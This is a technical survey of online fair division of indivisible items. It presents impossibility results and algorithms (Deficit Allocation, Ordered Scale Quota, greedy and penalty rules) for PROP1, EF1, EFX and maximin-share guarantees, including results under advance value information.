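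Choo, Fu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Approximate Proportionality in Online Fair Division* that three greedy rules cannot guarantee any positive fraction of PROP1. The first gives each item to the agent for whom it is the largest fraction of the total value that agent has seen so far, including that item. Suppose the first item is worth 1 to both agents and goes to agent 1, and every later item is worth 1 to agent 1 and 0.5 to agent 2. The $t$-th item is then $1/t$ of the value agent 1 has seen and $1/(t+1)$ of the value agent 2 has seen, so agent 1 gets every item. After 199 items, agent 2 has nothing, its proportional share is 50, and the most valuable item it missed is worth 1.

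The second rule gives each item to the agent with the smallest fraction of its total so far. It fails because one agent can keep receiving items it doesn't value while the other gets nothing. The third rule uses PROP1 directly, giving each item to the agent whose PROP1 ratio would be lowest without it. The adversary first sends items that only the better-off agent values. The rule gives them to the other agent, which brings the two ratios close together. The adversary then sends an item that each agent values as much as the best item it has missed. Whichever agent doesn't get it drops below the previous minimum ratio, and the adversary repeats the process.

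Neoh and Teh proved that no rule can do better. For any number of agents $n \ge 2$, any fixed $k$ and any $\alpha > 0$, no online algorithm can guarantee a fraction $\alpha$ of PROP$k$ against an adaptive adversary. The proof tracks how much room each agent has left before it violates the target. For two agents and exact PROP1, this *slack* is

$$r_i = \frac{u_i + b_i - \tfrac12 V_i}{b_i},$$

and PROP1 holds as long as neither slack is negative. Suppose the next item is worth $x$ times $b_i$ to agent $i$. Its slack rises by $x/2$ if it gets the item and falls by $x/2$ if it misses the item and $x \le 1$. If it misses the item and $x > 1$, the new item becomes its best missed item and its slack becomes $\frac12 + (r_i-1)/x$. An agent with a large surplus can therefore lose nearly all of it at once. A slack of 20 falls to 0.69 after a missed item with $x = 100$.

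The adversary uses three kinds of item. In units of each agent's best missed item, they are:

- a *reset* item, worth 0.1 to agent 1 and a large amount to agent 2
- a *test* item, worth 0.5 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2
- a *closing* item, worth 1 to both

If agent 1 takes the reset item, agent 2's slack drops below 0.75 and agent 1's rises by only 0.05. If agent 2 takes it, agent 1's slack falls by 0.05 and the adversary sends another reset item. This can happen only finitely many times, so agent 1 eventually takes a reset item.

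Next comes the test item. If agent 2 takes it, agent 1's slack falls by 0.25, and the adversary resets agent 2 again. If agent 1 takes it, agent 1's slack rises by 0.25, but agent 2's falls below 0.25. Agent 2 must then get the closing item, which lowers agent 1's slack by 0.5. Either way, agent 1 has lost at least 0.2 by the time agent 2's slack is back below 0.75. Here is one possible run, after each agent has received one item worth 1 to both:

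| Item | Recipient | Slack of agent 1 | Slack of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reset (0.1, 2) | 1 | 1.05 | 0.50 |
| Test (0.5, 1) | 1 | 1.30 | 0.00 |
| Closing (1, 1) | 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Test | 2 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Reset | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Test | 2 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Reset | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Test | 2 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Reset | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Test | 1 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
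| Closing | either | below 0 if 2 gets it | below 0 if 1 gets it |

Both slacks are below 0.5 before the last item, and whoever misses it loses 0.5. This run takes 13 items in all.

For a smaller fraction $\alpha$, an agent that misses an item loses only $\alpha/2$ per unit of the item's value, so the adversary needs a series of test items instead of one. Their values to agent 1 grow fast enough that it loses more from the first item it misses than it gained from all the earlier ones. For $\alpha = 1/10$, the proof uses 19 items, each worth 77 times as much to agent 1 as the one before.

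The impossibility extends to PROP$k$ because the $k$ best missed items are worth at most $k$ times the best one, so a fraction $\alpha$ of PROP$k$ is also a fraction $\alpha/k$ of PROP1. It extends to more than two agents because the adversary can make every item worthless to all but two of them. Randomising does not help, since the adversary's strategy works against every possible sequence of recipients. Knowing $T$ does not help either, since the adversary can work out the longest sequence it might need, announce that length and fill any remaining places with worthless items. Neoh and Teh also show that guaranteeing a fraction of EF1, EFX or the maximin share would guarantee a fraction of PROP$k$ for some $k$, so no algorithm can guarantee a fraction of any of these.

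The adversary relies on items that are nearly worthless to one agent and very valuable to the other. *Online Fair Division under Eligibility Constraints* (2026) excludes such items by assuming that each item has the same value for every agent eligible to receive it. A deterministic rule then reaches PROP1 within a factor of order $\log n$, however many items arrive. If every item has value 1, the rule gives each one to the eligible agent furthest below a fixed fraction of its share. Otherwise, it first rounds the values up to powers of 2.

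A lower bound nearly matches this. The first item is open to all the agents, the second to everyone except the recipient of the first, and so on until only one agent has received nothing. Dividing each item equally among the agents eligible for it would give that agent a share of $\frac1n + \frac1{n-1} + \dots + \frac12$, which is about 4.2 for 100 agents, while the best item it missed is worth 1.

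### A guarantee that shrinks slowly

A fraction of PROP1 that depends on $T$ is still possible. Du and Sun give a deterministic algorithm that guarantees a fraction of order $1/\log(nt)$ after every item $t$, without knowing $T$. For a fixed number of agents, this is far better than the $1/\sqrt t$ that follows from the rule of Kahana and colleagues.

The algorithm tracks each agent's debt, which is a target fraction of $V_i$ minus $u_i$, all divided by the largest value the agent has seen in any item so far. The target must be below the full proportional share because Kahana and colleagues proved that an adversary can make shortfalls from the full share grow as $\sqrt t$. With a lower target, an even division of the items reduces debts on average, and only rare runs of bad luck can make them large.

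The algorithm gives each item to the agent that makes the total penalty smallest, where the penalty grows exponentially with agents' debts. Another term in the penalty offsets the jumps that occur when an agent sees an item more valuable to it than any before. Bounding the penalty limits every debt to order $\log(nt)$. The most valuable item an agent has seen is either in its bundle or among those it missed, so that item is worth at most $u_i+b_i$ to the agent. The limit on debt therefore guarantees each agent a fraction of PROP1.

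Du and Sun also proved that for a fixed number of agents and large enough $T$, an adaptive adversary can hold any deterministic algorithm to at most $4n\log\log T/\log T$ of PROP1. As functions of $T$, the two results therefore differ by at most a factor of order $\log\log T$. The upper limit falls slowly with $T$. With two agents and natural logarithms, it drops below 1 only after about 200 billion items and is still 0.19 at $T = 10^{100}$.

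### Lotteries against an oblivious adversary

If the adversary has to fix all the values in advance, random choices give guarantees that do not depend on $T$. Choo and colleagues proved that uniform random allocation achieves at least a $3/(32\ln(n/\delta))$ fraction of PROP1 with probability at least $1-\delta$. If some item is worth at least that fraction of an agent's proportional share, the agent either has the item or can count it as the missing one. Otherwise, the value of the agent's random bundle is a sum of many small independent amounts, which rarely falls far below its average.

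The logarithm is unavoidable for this rule. Suppose each of 100 agents values its own separate set of 400 items at 1 each and all other items at 0, so every agent's proportional share is 4. A given agent misses all 400 of its items with probability $0.99^{400} \approx 1.8\%$, and the chance that this happens to at least one agent is about 84%. That agent reaches only a quarter of PROP1, because adding one missing item would bring its value to 1. Larger sets make such a failure less likely but more severe.

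The Like rule avoids this failure because it draws only among agents who value the item. Neoh and Teh proved that if at most $\kappa$ agents value each item, with $\kappa \ge 2$, the Like rule guarantees a fraction of PROP1 of order $n/(\kappa\ln(n/\delta))$, up to a maximum of 1. With $n = 1{,}000$ agents and a failure probability of $\delta = 0.001$, the Like rule gives full PROP1 if at most six agents value each item. If every agent values every item, the two rules are identical.

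The Like rule can also create more envy than uniform random allocation. Suppose two of 100 agents want all 10,000 items and the others want none. Each of the two gets about 5,000 items under the Like rule and about 100 under uniform random allocation, so both are about fifty times better off under the Like rule. But the difference between their bundles has a standard deviation of 100 under the Like rule and about 14 under uniform random allocation.

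Neither rule uses past allocations, so neither can compensate an unlucky agent. Cohen and colleagues show that, over a wide range of $\delta$, even a rule that uses past allocations cannot improve on the logarithm if its only other information is which agents value each item. Their hard input mixes items worth 1 with items worth almost nothing. Such a rule cannot tell them apart, so it is likely enough to leave some agent with none of the valuable ones.

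### Deficit Allocation

The Deficit Allocation rule of Cohen and colleagues uses both memory and values. It sorts each agent's items into scales, so that one scale holds values from 1 up to 2, the next values from 2 up to 4, and so on. For each agent and scale it keeps a deficit that starts at 0. When an item arrives that $m$ agents value, the rule looks up each one's deficit $y$ at the scale of its value for the item, and draws the recipient with probabilities proportional to

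$$w(y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{(4/3)^y-1}{3}\right).$$

Each of the $m$ agents then adds $1/m$ to the deficit it used, and the recipient subtracts 6 from its own, stopping at 0.

Suppose two agents value every item on the same scale. A fair coin toss decides who gets the first item, and the loser's deficit becomes 0.5, which gives it a 51% chance of getting the next one. After ten losses in a row its deficit is 5, and it has a 74% chance against a rival with deficit 0. After twenty losses the chance is 99.6%. The weight rises so steeply with the deficit that a deficit of $y$ or more has probability at most $e^{-((4/3)^y-1)}$, which is 4% for $y=5$ and about one in 19 million for $y=10$. To make this probability as small as $\delta$, $y$ only has to grow like $\log\log(1/\delta)$.

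The guarantee compares each agent's bundle with $\mu_i$, the value it would get if each item were divided equally among those who value it. Since each received item cancels at most 6 units of deficit, and values within a scale differ by less than a factor of 2, $\mu_i$ is at most $12u_i$ plus a term for the remaining deficits. That term gives each scale a weight proportional to its values, so the scales far below the agent's best item count for little. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every agent satisfies

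$$\mu_i \le 12u_i + 4B\nu_i, \qquad B = \frac{\ln(1+2\ln(2n/\delta))}{\ln(4/3)},$$

where $\nu_i$ is the value of its best item. That item is in the agent's bundle or among those it missed, so $\nu_i \le u_i+b_i$, and the allocation reaches at least $n/(\kappa(12+4B))$ of PROP1, up to a maximum of 1. The algorithm does not need to know $\delta$, $\kappa$ or $T$.

The separate scales prevent many low-value items from making up for a lost valuable one. But an agent with a large deficit at one scale can take an item that another agent values at a different scale. Cohen and colleagues show that the rule can therefore leave an agent below its proportional share in expectation, even with two agents and two items.

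A refined version uses narrower scales and smaller subtractions. For any fixed $\varepsilon$, it gives each agent at least $(1-\varepsilon)\mu_i - O(\log\log(n/\delta))\,\nu_i$. An agent whose share is large compared with its best item therefore gets nearly the whole share, even without counting a missed item. In general, the refined version achieves $1-\varepsilon$ of PROP$k$ for $k = O(\log\log(n/\delta))$. Cohen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the order $\log\log(n/\delta)$ in the guarantee relative to $\mu_i$, as long as $\delta$ is not extremely small. But every allocation is PROP1 for the inputs in their proof, so their result does not rule out a better PROP1 guarantee.

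### Ordered Scale Quota

A second rule, *Ordered Scale Quota*, which another team developed independently, gives such a guarantee. It also uses scales, but each one spans a factor of $q = (3+\sqrt5)/2 \approx 2.618$. It goes through the agents in a fixed order and uses a group size $k$ of about $(\ln n)^2$.

1. When an item reaches agent $j$, the rule includes the agent with probability $k/(n+k-j)$. If the agent is not included, the item moves on.
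2. If the agent is included, the item counts as a visit at the scale of the agent's value for it. Visits at each scale form groups of $k$, and the rule has secretly drawn one winning position in each group.
3. The agent gets the item if the visit is at the winning position. Otherwise the item moves on to the next agent.
4. An item that nobody wins goes to an agent drawn uniformly at random.

Each agent receives each item with probability exactly $1/n$. With two agents and $k=2$, for example, the rule includes agent 1 with probability 2/3, and an included agent takes the item half the time, so agent 1 takes it with probability 1/3. Agent 2 is always included if the item reaches it, and takes it with probability $\frac23 \times \frac12 = \frac13$. With the remaining probability of 1/3, the item goes to either agent with equal chances. Each agent therefore receives exactly its proportional share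 in expectation and envies no one ex ante, which Deficit Allocation does not ensure.

Grouping improves on a plain lottery because the agent wins exactly one of every $k$ visits at similar values, so it cannot lose indefinitely. The $k-1$ losing visits in a finished group are each worth less than $q$ times the item the agent won in that group. Unfinished groups contain at most $k-1$ losing visits at each scale, and the scales shrink by a factor of $q$, so these visits are together worth at most $q(k-1)$ times the best missed item. So the agent's total value for all its visits is at most about $qk(u_i+b_i)$.

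That total is also predictable. An agent is visited by about $k$ times as many items as it will receive, so chance matters much less than in a plain lottery, and the total is close to $kV_i/n$ with high probability. Combining the two facts gives $u_i+b_i$ of at least about $V_i/(qn)$, a fraction $1/q \approx 0.382$ of the share. In full, the fraction is

$$\frac{\eta}{q + \ln(n/\delta)/(\ln n)^{3/2}}$$

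with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\eta$ tends to 1 as $n$ grows. If $\delta$ is a fixed power of $1/n$, this tends to 0.382. The expected fraction that the worst-off agent reaches also tends to at least 0.382, compared with about $1/\ln n$ under uniform random allocation. The team used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to generate and refine the proofs and then checked them.

For 1,000 agents who all value every item, the proven formulas give:

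| Failure probability $\delta$ | Uniform random | Deficit Allocation | Ordered Scale Quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.235 |
| $10^{-100}$ | 0.0004 | 0.010 | 0.051 |
| $10^{-1000}$ | 0.00004 | 0.0077 | 0.0061 |

These are minimum guarantees, and the rules may do better in practice. Deficit Allocation's guarantee is better only when $\ln(n/\delta)$ exceeds $(\ln n)^{3/2}$ by a factor of order $\log\log n$. With these constants and 1,000 agents, this happens once $\delta$ falls to around $10^{-760}$, a failure probability too small to have practical meaning.

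Deficit Allocation still has an advantage over Ordered Scale Quota when few agents want each item. With 1,000 agents and $\delta=0.001$, it gives full PROP1 if at most 16 agents want each item. Ordered Scale Quota gives every agent the same chance of receiving each item, and the formula for its guarantee stays below 0.382.

Cohen and colleagues present Deficit Allocation as the stronger of the two, but they compare it with an earlier version of the other, called *Layered Scale Quota*, whose fraction was of order $\sqrt{\log n}/\log(n/\delta)$. The newer version is stronger than Deficit Allocation for all but tiny $\delta$. It also shows that the expected fraction of PROP1 can stay above a constant as $n$ grows, which Cohen and colleagues list as an open question. The best possible constant is still unknown.

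### Limits for EF1, EFX and maximin shares

No similar guarantee is possible for the stronger notions. Take two agents and three items, and let the adversary toss two coins before the algorithm starts. The first coin picks one of the agents as the target, and the second decides whether the third item is valuable:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 (worthless ending) | Item 3 (valuable ending) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
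| Target | 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Other agent | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |

Item 1 does not reveal which agent is the target, so the target gets it half the time. When that happens, the algorithm fails for one of the two endings. If the target also gets item 2, the other agent is left with nothing under the worthless ending. If the other agent gets item 2, both agents need item 3 to reach their maximin shares under the valuable ending. Without it, the target holds 1 when its maximin share is 100, and the other agent holds 0.01 when its maximin share is 1. The algorithm's overall chance of success is therefore at most 3/4. The same counting holds for EF1.

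Making 100 larger and 0.01 smaller in proportion rules out any positive fraction with the same probability. With $n+1$ items, giving the first $n$ to different agents always satisfies PROP1, because each agent then misses at most $n$ items, each worth no more than $b_i$.

For maximin shares, Cohen and colleagues extend an earlier two-agent construction to any number of agents. On some input, the chance of reaching any positive fraction of the maximin share is at most 5/6, or 3/4 if $n$ is even. They also prove that the best achievable chance of EF1 with $n$ agents shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows, even when the number of items is proportional to $n$. The constants in that proof are so small that it gives no limit below roughly 200,000 agents. For smaller groups, the useful limit is $(n+1)/(2n)$, or 55% for ten agents, from the paper on Layered Scale Quota.

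EFX is even harder to guarantee. Suppose all agents agree on the values, and each item is worth far more than all the earlier ones together. When an agent that already holds something gets a new item, the others still envy that agent after an older item is removed, because the new item is worth far more than their bundles. EFX can therefore hold only when the newest item has just gone to an agent with nothing, which happens at most $n$ times. If the adversary stops after a random number of items between 1 and $K$, the chance that EFX holds at the end is at most $n/K$, which the adversary can make as small as it likes by choosing a large $K$. Cohen and colleagues prove that even with only $n+1$ items and a known $T$, some input limits the chance to $1/n!$, or 1 in 3.6 million for ten agents.

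### Removing more items

Allowing more removals changes this. Cohen and colleagues show that the Like rule reaches a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of EF$k$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

$$k \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{n(n-1)}{\delta}.$$

For ten agents, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the number of removals is 37 whether a thousand or a billion items arrive.

To see why, we can go through the items that agent $i$ values, from most to least valuable to $i$. This order doesn't affect the probabilities because the draws are independent. A score rises by 1 when agent $j$ has the item and falls by $1/(1-\varepsilon)$ when agent $i$ has it. Agent $i$ is at least as likely as $j$ to win each item, so the score tends to fall, and the chance that it ever exceeds $k$ is at most $e^{-\varepsilon k/2}$, however long the list. If the score never exceeds $k$, then at every point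 in the list, $i$ has at least $1-\varepsilon$ times as many items as $j$ has beyond $j$'s first $k$. Because this is true at every point, $i$'s items are also worth at least $1-\varepsilon$ times as much to $i$ as $j$'s items beyond the first $k$.

The lottery in the second section compared the two bundles exactly, so it had no such drift, and the gap grew as $\sqrt T$. Accepting a fixed percentage loss removes the dependence on $T$. The logarithm in $k$ is necessary for the Like rule. It is an open question whether a rule with memory could need fewer removals.

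### How much value the rules waste

None of these fairness notions prevents waste. If two agents each value only one of two items, and each gets the item that only the other values, both end with zero value. The allocation is still PROP1 and EF1, because each agent can add the item it wanted to its own bundle for PROP1, or remove it from the other's bundle for EF1.

Ordered Scale Quota gives each agent the same expected value as uniform random allocation, so it is no more efficient ex ante, despite its strong PROP1 guarantee.

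The Like rule and Deficit Allocation never give an item to an agent who values it at 0 if another agent wants it, so both are fully efficient when all values are 0 or 1. Both rules lose this advantage when every agent has a positive value for every item. On the earlier sequence of 1,000 items worth 1 or 0.1, the Like rule is the same as uniform random allocation. Deficit Allocation starts each half with new scales and no deficits, so by symmetry it also splits each half evenly in expectation and achieves only 55% of the maximum total value.

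The refined version of Deficit Allocation guarantees some efficiency ex post. If no item is large compared with any agent's share, every agent gets at least $(1-\varepsilon)V_i/n$ with high probability, so the final allocation is $(1-\varepsilon)/n$-Pareto efficient. The guarantee is weak, but uniform random allocation needs much smaller items to match it. Items must be smaller than an agent's share by a factor of order $\log(n/\delta)$ under uniform random allocation, compared with $\log\log(n/\delta)$ under Deficit Allocation.

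Greedy rules can waste much less on ordinary inputs. Choo and colleagues simulated 8 agents and 40 items, with 500 trials for each of several kinds of random values. One rule gives each item to the agent for whom it makes up the largest share of that agent's total value so far. With independent uniform values, it reached 94.6% of the highest social welfare, but only 0.775 of PROP1 on average. When each agent wanted each item with probability 0.6, at a value between 0.8 and 1, this rule's welfare was about the same, but its PROP1 fraction fell to 0.423. Another rule favors the agent that has received the smallest fraction of its total value. It was at or near full PROP1 in these trials, but reached only 64% of the highest welfare with uniform values, and 30% when each item was worth a lot to one agent and little to the rest.

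## What advance information about values makes possible

If an algorithm knows nothing about later items, an adaptive adversary can prevent it from guaranteeing any fixed fraction of PROP1. A platform that has run for some time can often forecast something about later items, and a little such information changes the results. The theorems below concern indivisible items and three kinds of information: each agent's largest value for any single item, each agent's total value, and the full list of each agent's values without the order of arrival. The adversary still reacts to every allocation, but the values it chooses must match the information the algorithm received in advance.

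### The largest value of a single item

Let $p_i$ be agent $i$'s largest value for any item in the sequence. The impossibility proof for PROP1 depends on items far more valuable to an agent than any before, which wipe out its earlier surplus. Knowing $p_i$ in advance fixes the scale of the agent's values and rules this out. The agent either receives the item worth $p_i$ or misses it, so $u_i+b_i \ge p_i$ whatever the algorithm does.

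Choo and colleagues used this information to guarantee $1/n$ of PROP1. Du and Sun raised the fraction to 1/2 for any number of agents, and Neoh and Teh independently reached 19/30. None of these algorithms requires $T$ as an input.

The argument for 1/2 considers an algorithm that aims to give each agent a fraction $\rho$ of its total value, counting one missed item. The algorithm credits every agent with $p_i$ at the start and ignores the first item worth $p_i$ when it arrives, whoever gets it. Agent $i$'s margin above the target, $s_i$, is measured in units of $p_i$ and starts at $1-\rho$. An item worth a fraction $z_i$ of $p_i$ raises the margin by $(1-\rho)z_i$ if agent $i$ receives it and lowers it by $\rho z_i$ otherwise. If the margin is positive at the end, then $u_i+b_i > \rho V_i$.

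Each item goes to the agent that makes $\sum_i 1/s_i$ smallest. To show that this sum never rises, consider a lottery that gives the item to agent $i$ with probability

$$\rho\left(1+\frac{(1-\rho)z_i}{s_i}\right),$$

which is just enough to keep $1/s_i$ unchanged on average. If at most $\kappa$ agents value each item, these probabilities add up to at most $\rho\kappa+\rho(1-\rho)\sum_i 1/s_i$. The sum starts at $n/(1-\rho)$, so the total is at most $\rho(\kappa+n)$, which equals 1 when $\rho = 1/(n+\kappa)$. The lottery is therefore possible, and the best single recipient does at least as well as its average. Because the sum stays at or below $n/(1-\rho)$, every margin stays at or above $(1-\rho)/n$. That is more than $\rho$, so missing one more item cannot make a margin negative.

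This gives $n/(n+\kappa)$ of PROP1 when at most $\kappa$ of the $n$ agents value each item. If every agent may value every item, the fraction is 1/2. With ten agents and at most two who value each item, it is about 83%.

To reach 19/30, Neoh and Teh replace $1/s$ with a function $f$ that behaves like $1/s$ near zero and like a logarithm around 1. They add $\rho$ to each margin before applying $f$, so every term starts at $f(1)$, which is below 30/19. With $\rho = 19/(30n)$, the total therefore starts below $1/\rho$, while an agent whose margin had fallen to zero would contribute more than $1/\rho$ alone. Their proof does not use the lottery. It shows that some agent's term falls by at least as much as the other terms rise in total. They first proved 1/2, then used OpenAI's GPT-6 to improve the bound, and checked and refined the argument. With ten agents, the fraction $n/(n+\kappa)$ is still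 larger than 19/30 when at most five want each item.

These rules can waste a lot of value. Suppose an item is worth 1 to agent 2 and 100 to agent 1, who values no item at more than 100. If this is the first item worth 100 to agent 1, the rule ignores agent 1's value and gives the item to agent 2.

### When the forecast is wrong

Choo and colleagues assume that a forecast never falls below the true largest value, which lies between $(1-\varepsilon)p_i$ and $p_i$. The algorithm treats the first item worth at least $(1-\varepsilon)p_i$ as if it were worth exactly $p_i$. This exaggerates one value by at most $\varepsilon p_i$, while $u_i+b_i$ is at least $(1-\varepsilon)p_i$, so the error is limited relative to what the agent can count. A rule that guarantees a fraction $\alpha$ of PROP1 with exact forecasts then guarantees

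$$\frac{\alpha(1-\varepsilon)}{1-\alpha\varepsilon/n}.$$

If forecasts may be off by up to 10% in either direction, dividing them by 0.9 ensures that they are never too low and makes $\varepsilon$ about 0.18. For ten agents, the guarantee then falls from 63% of PROP1 to 52%.

This method requires a limit on the error, but another rule from Du and Sun does not. It combines the reciprocal penalty with the exponential penalty from their algorithm for the case without advance information, and gives each item to the agent that makes the combined penalty smallest. The rule guarantees 1/2 of PROP1 if the forecasts are exact and a fraction of order $1/\log(nT)$ however wrong they are.

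### What the largest value cannot do

Du and Sun prove that, even with exact forecasts, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee two agents whose largest value is 1 more than $1-\frac{1}{64\cdot 518}$, or about 99.997%, of PROP1. Their adversary tracks the margins $2(u_i+b_i)-V_i$, which must be nonnegative for PROP1 to hold.

The adversary starts with three items worth 1 to both agents. If one agent gets all three, the other's margin is $-1$. Otherwise the margins are 3 and 1. The adversary then sends pairs of items, choosing them in response to the allocation, and each pair lowers the sum of the margins by 1/64. When one agent has almost no margin left, the adversary sends five final items. The algorithm has to give the first four to that agent, and the fifth makes one of the margins negative. The sequence has at most 518 items, each worth between 1/64 and 1.

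The best possible fraction therefore lies somewhere between 63.3% and 99.997%, and Neoh and Teh list its value as an open question.

Choo and colleagues prove that knowing the largest values guarantees no positive fraction of two stronger notions, EF1 and the maximin share. To see the difficulty for EF1, suppose two agents both have a largest value of 1, and agent 1 gets a first item worth 1 to both. The next five items are each worth 1 to agent 1 and are worth 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 in turn to agent 2. If agent 1 takes any of these, the adversary makes all later items worthless. Agent 2 then values its own bundle at less than a ninth of agent 1's bundle without the first item. If agent 2 gets all five, agent 1 holds 1 and values agent 2's bundle at 4 after removing an item. More items with larger steps push both fractions towards zero. PROP1 is easier here because agent 2 can count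 the first item towards its own share.

### Combining PROP1 with low envy

Neoh and Teh also show that one allocation can reach 19/30 of PROP1 and keep envy low. The algorithm must know $T$ and each agent's exact largest value. If $T \ge n\log n$, the maximum envy is of order $\sqrt{T\log n/n}$ after dividing each agent's values by its largest value. The penalty rule from the second section achieves the same order, but it isn't designed to satisfy PROP1.

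The algorithm adds an exponential envy penalty to the PROP1 penalty and multiplies each envy term by a factor that depends on the PROP1 margin of the envied agent. Giving an item to agent $j$ may increase the others' envy of $j$, but it improves $j$'s margin, which reduces the factor on that envy. The proof shows that either choosing a random recipient limits both penalties on average, or one agent's improvement outweighs every increase.

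The constants make this result purely theoretical for now. With 10 agents, the envy bound is weaker than the trivial limit of $T$ unless there are more than two trillion items. A simpler version guarantees only a fraction of order $1/\log n$ of PROP1, but limits envy to $11\sqrt{T\log n/n}$. For 10 agents and 10,000 items, this limit is 528, compared with 480 for the penalty rule.

### Each agent's total value

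Knowing each agent's total value for all items in advance is enough to guarantee exact PROP1 for any number of agents. Neoh, Peters and Teh prove this in *Online Fair Division with Additional Information*, using a greedy rule that also guarantees EF1 for two agents.

The rule scales each agent's total value to 1 and starts with every agent active. When an item arrives, each active agent's score is the value of its bundle plus $\frac{n-1}{n}$ times the value of the most valuable item it has missed, counting the new item as missed. Agents whose score is at least $1/n$ become inactive. The item goes to the active agent who values it most. Once nobody is active, all remaining items go to agent 1.

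The proof shows that every agent ends with

$$u_i + \frac{n-1}{n}\,b_i \ge \frac1n,$$

which implies PROP1. An agent that became inactive satisfies this because its score had already reached $1/n$. Now take an agent $i$ who stays active throughout. Every item that a rival $j$ received was worth at least as much to $j$ as to $i$. When $j$ got its last item $h_j$, its score was still below $1/n$. So $i$ values the rest of $j$'s bundle, plus $\frac{n-1}{n}$ of $h_j$, at less than $1/n$. Summing over the $n-1$ rivals, $i$ values all their bundles together at less than $\frac{n-1}{n}$ plus $\frac1n$ of their last items. Each of those last items is worth at most $b_i$ to $i$, and the total is 1, which gives the inequality.

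For two agents, the inequality becomes $2u_i+b_i \ge 1$. Agent $i$ values the other bundle at $1-u_i$, so after removing the item $i$ values most from that bundle, $i$ values the rest at no more than $u_i$, which is the EF1 condition.

In the three-item example from the first section, with each agent's total value scaled to 10, the rule makes an agent inactive at a score of 5. Agent 1 takes item 1, which it values at 5 against agent 2's 4. When item 2 arrives, agent 1's score is $5+2.5$, so it becomes inactive and agent 2 gets the item. When item 3 arrives, agent 2's score is $4+2$, so nobody is active and agent 1 receives an item it values at 0. The result is EF1 but not Pareto efficient. The proof allows any recipient once nobody is active, so giving leftover items to whoever values them most would keep the guarantee and, in this example, produce the efficient allocation with values 5 and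 6.

Suppose the algorithm knows only that an agent's total lies between 90 and 100. If it uses the lower figure, the rule still guarantees that agent 90% of PROP1, but the EF1 guarantee for two agents holds only up to an error of 10, the width of the interval. For instance, suppose agent 1 values two items at 100 and 0, with a known total of 100, and agent 2 values them at 90 and 10. Both agents become inactive when the first item arrives, and agent 1 gets both items. Agent 2 gets nothing and still values agent 1's bundle at 10 after the first item is removed, so the allocation reaches no positive fraction of EF1.

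### Why totals are not enough for three agents

Neoh, Peters and Teh also prove that, with three or more agents, known totals give no positive fraction of EF1. Consider three agents who each have a total of 3,000. Item 1 is worth 100 to everyone, and we can call its recipient agent 1. Item 2 is worth 1,000 to agent 1 and 10 to the others. Two more items follow, and their values depend on who gets item 2:

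| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 800 |
| Agents 2 and 3, if agent 1 gets item 2 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 2,889 |
| Agents 2 and 3, if agent 2 gets item 2 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 2,790 |

If agent 1 gets item 2, agents 2 and 3 must each get one of the last two items, since otherwise one of them has nothing. The agent who gets item 3 values its own bundle at 1, but values agent 1's bundle at 10 even after item 1 is removed.

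Suppose instead that item 2 goes to agent 2 (agent 3 is no different). Agent 3 now needs at least one of the last two items. That leaves three possibilities:

- Agent 1 gets the other one. Agent 2 holds 10 and values agent 1's bundle at 100 after removing the best item.
- Agent 2 gets the other one. Agent 1 holds 100 and values agent 2's bundle at 800 or 1,000 after removing the best item.
- Agent 3 gets both. Agent 2 holds 10 and values agent 3's bundle at 100 after removing the best item.

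No algorithm can guarantee more than a 1/8 approximation of envy-freeness up to one item (EF1) here, and the best possible guarantee approaches zero as the values are spread further apart. Both possible endings of the sequence have the same total value, so knowing that total in advance does not help the algorithm place item 2.

The results for maximin shares are similar. Zhou, Bai and Wu (2023), in *Multi-Agent Online Scheduling*, showed that known totals are enough to guarantee two agents half of their maximin shares, the best possible fraction, but that no positive fraction can be guaranteed for three or more agents. Their rule does not guarantee PROP1. If two agents both value six items at 3.99, 0.01, 3, 3, 3 and 3, the rule can give the first two items to agent 1 and the rest to agent 2. Agent 1 then has 4, and adding a missed item brings it to 7, below its proportional share of 8. The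 greedy rule guarantees two agents both PROP1 and half of their maximin shares, because EF1 implies at least half the maximin share when there are two agents.

### The full list of values without the order

A *frequency prediction* gives every value that each agent will have and how often it will occur. It does not give when each value will occur or which values of different agents belong to the same item. Such a prediction is plausible when items fall into a moderate number of types and past data predict how many of each type will arrive.

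A share is a number that depends only on an agent's own list of values and on $n$, and is used as a guarantee of how much value the agent receives. The maximin share is an example. Neoh, Peters and Teh prove that if it is always possible to give every agent its share when all items are available at once, then an online algorithm with frequency predictions can do so too.

The algorithm sorts each agent's list of values from highest to lowest and creates imaginary items that all agents rank in the same order. It finds an allocation of these items that gives everyone their share, and turns it into a picking order by recording who gets the best item, who gets the second best, and so on. When a real item arrives, the algorithm crosses its values off the lists and simulates the remaining picks, using the real item and imaginary items made from the remaining values. The item goes to the agent who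 picks it in the simulation, and the algorithm deletes the turn in which that agent picked it.

For example, suppose agent 1's values are 7, 4 and 1, agent 2's are 6, 5 and 1, and the picking order is 1, 2, 1. The imaginary allocation gives agent 1 a value of 8 and agent 2 a value of 5. If the first real item is worth 4 to agent 1 and 6 to agent 2, then in the simulation agent 1 picks an imaginary item worth 7 and agent 2 picks the real one. Agent 2 therefore gets the real item, worth 6, and agent 1 gets the next two, worth 8 in total.

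Agents never do worse than in the imaginary allocation because identical rankings are the worst case. The agent picking in turn $k$ finds at most $k-1$ items gone, so it can always take an item worth at least the $k$th value on its list.

When all items are available at once, the best known guarantee for any number of agents is a $\frac34+\frac{3}{3836}$ fraction of the maximin share, or just over 75%. With advance information about values, the same guarantee is now possible when items arrive one at a time. Two agents can also be guaranteed full EFX, but three or more cannot be guaranteed any positive fraction of it.

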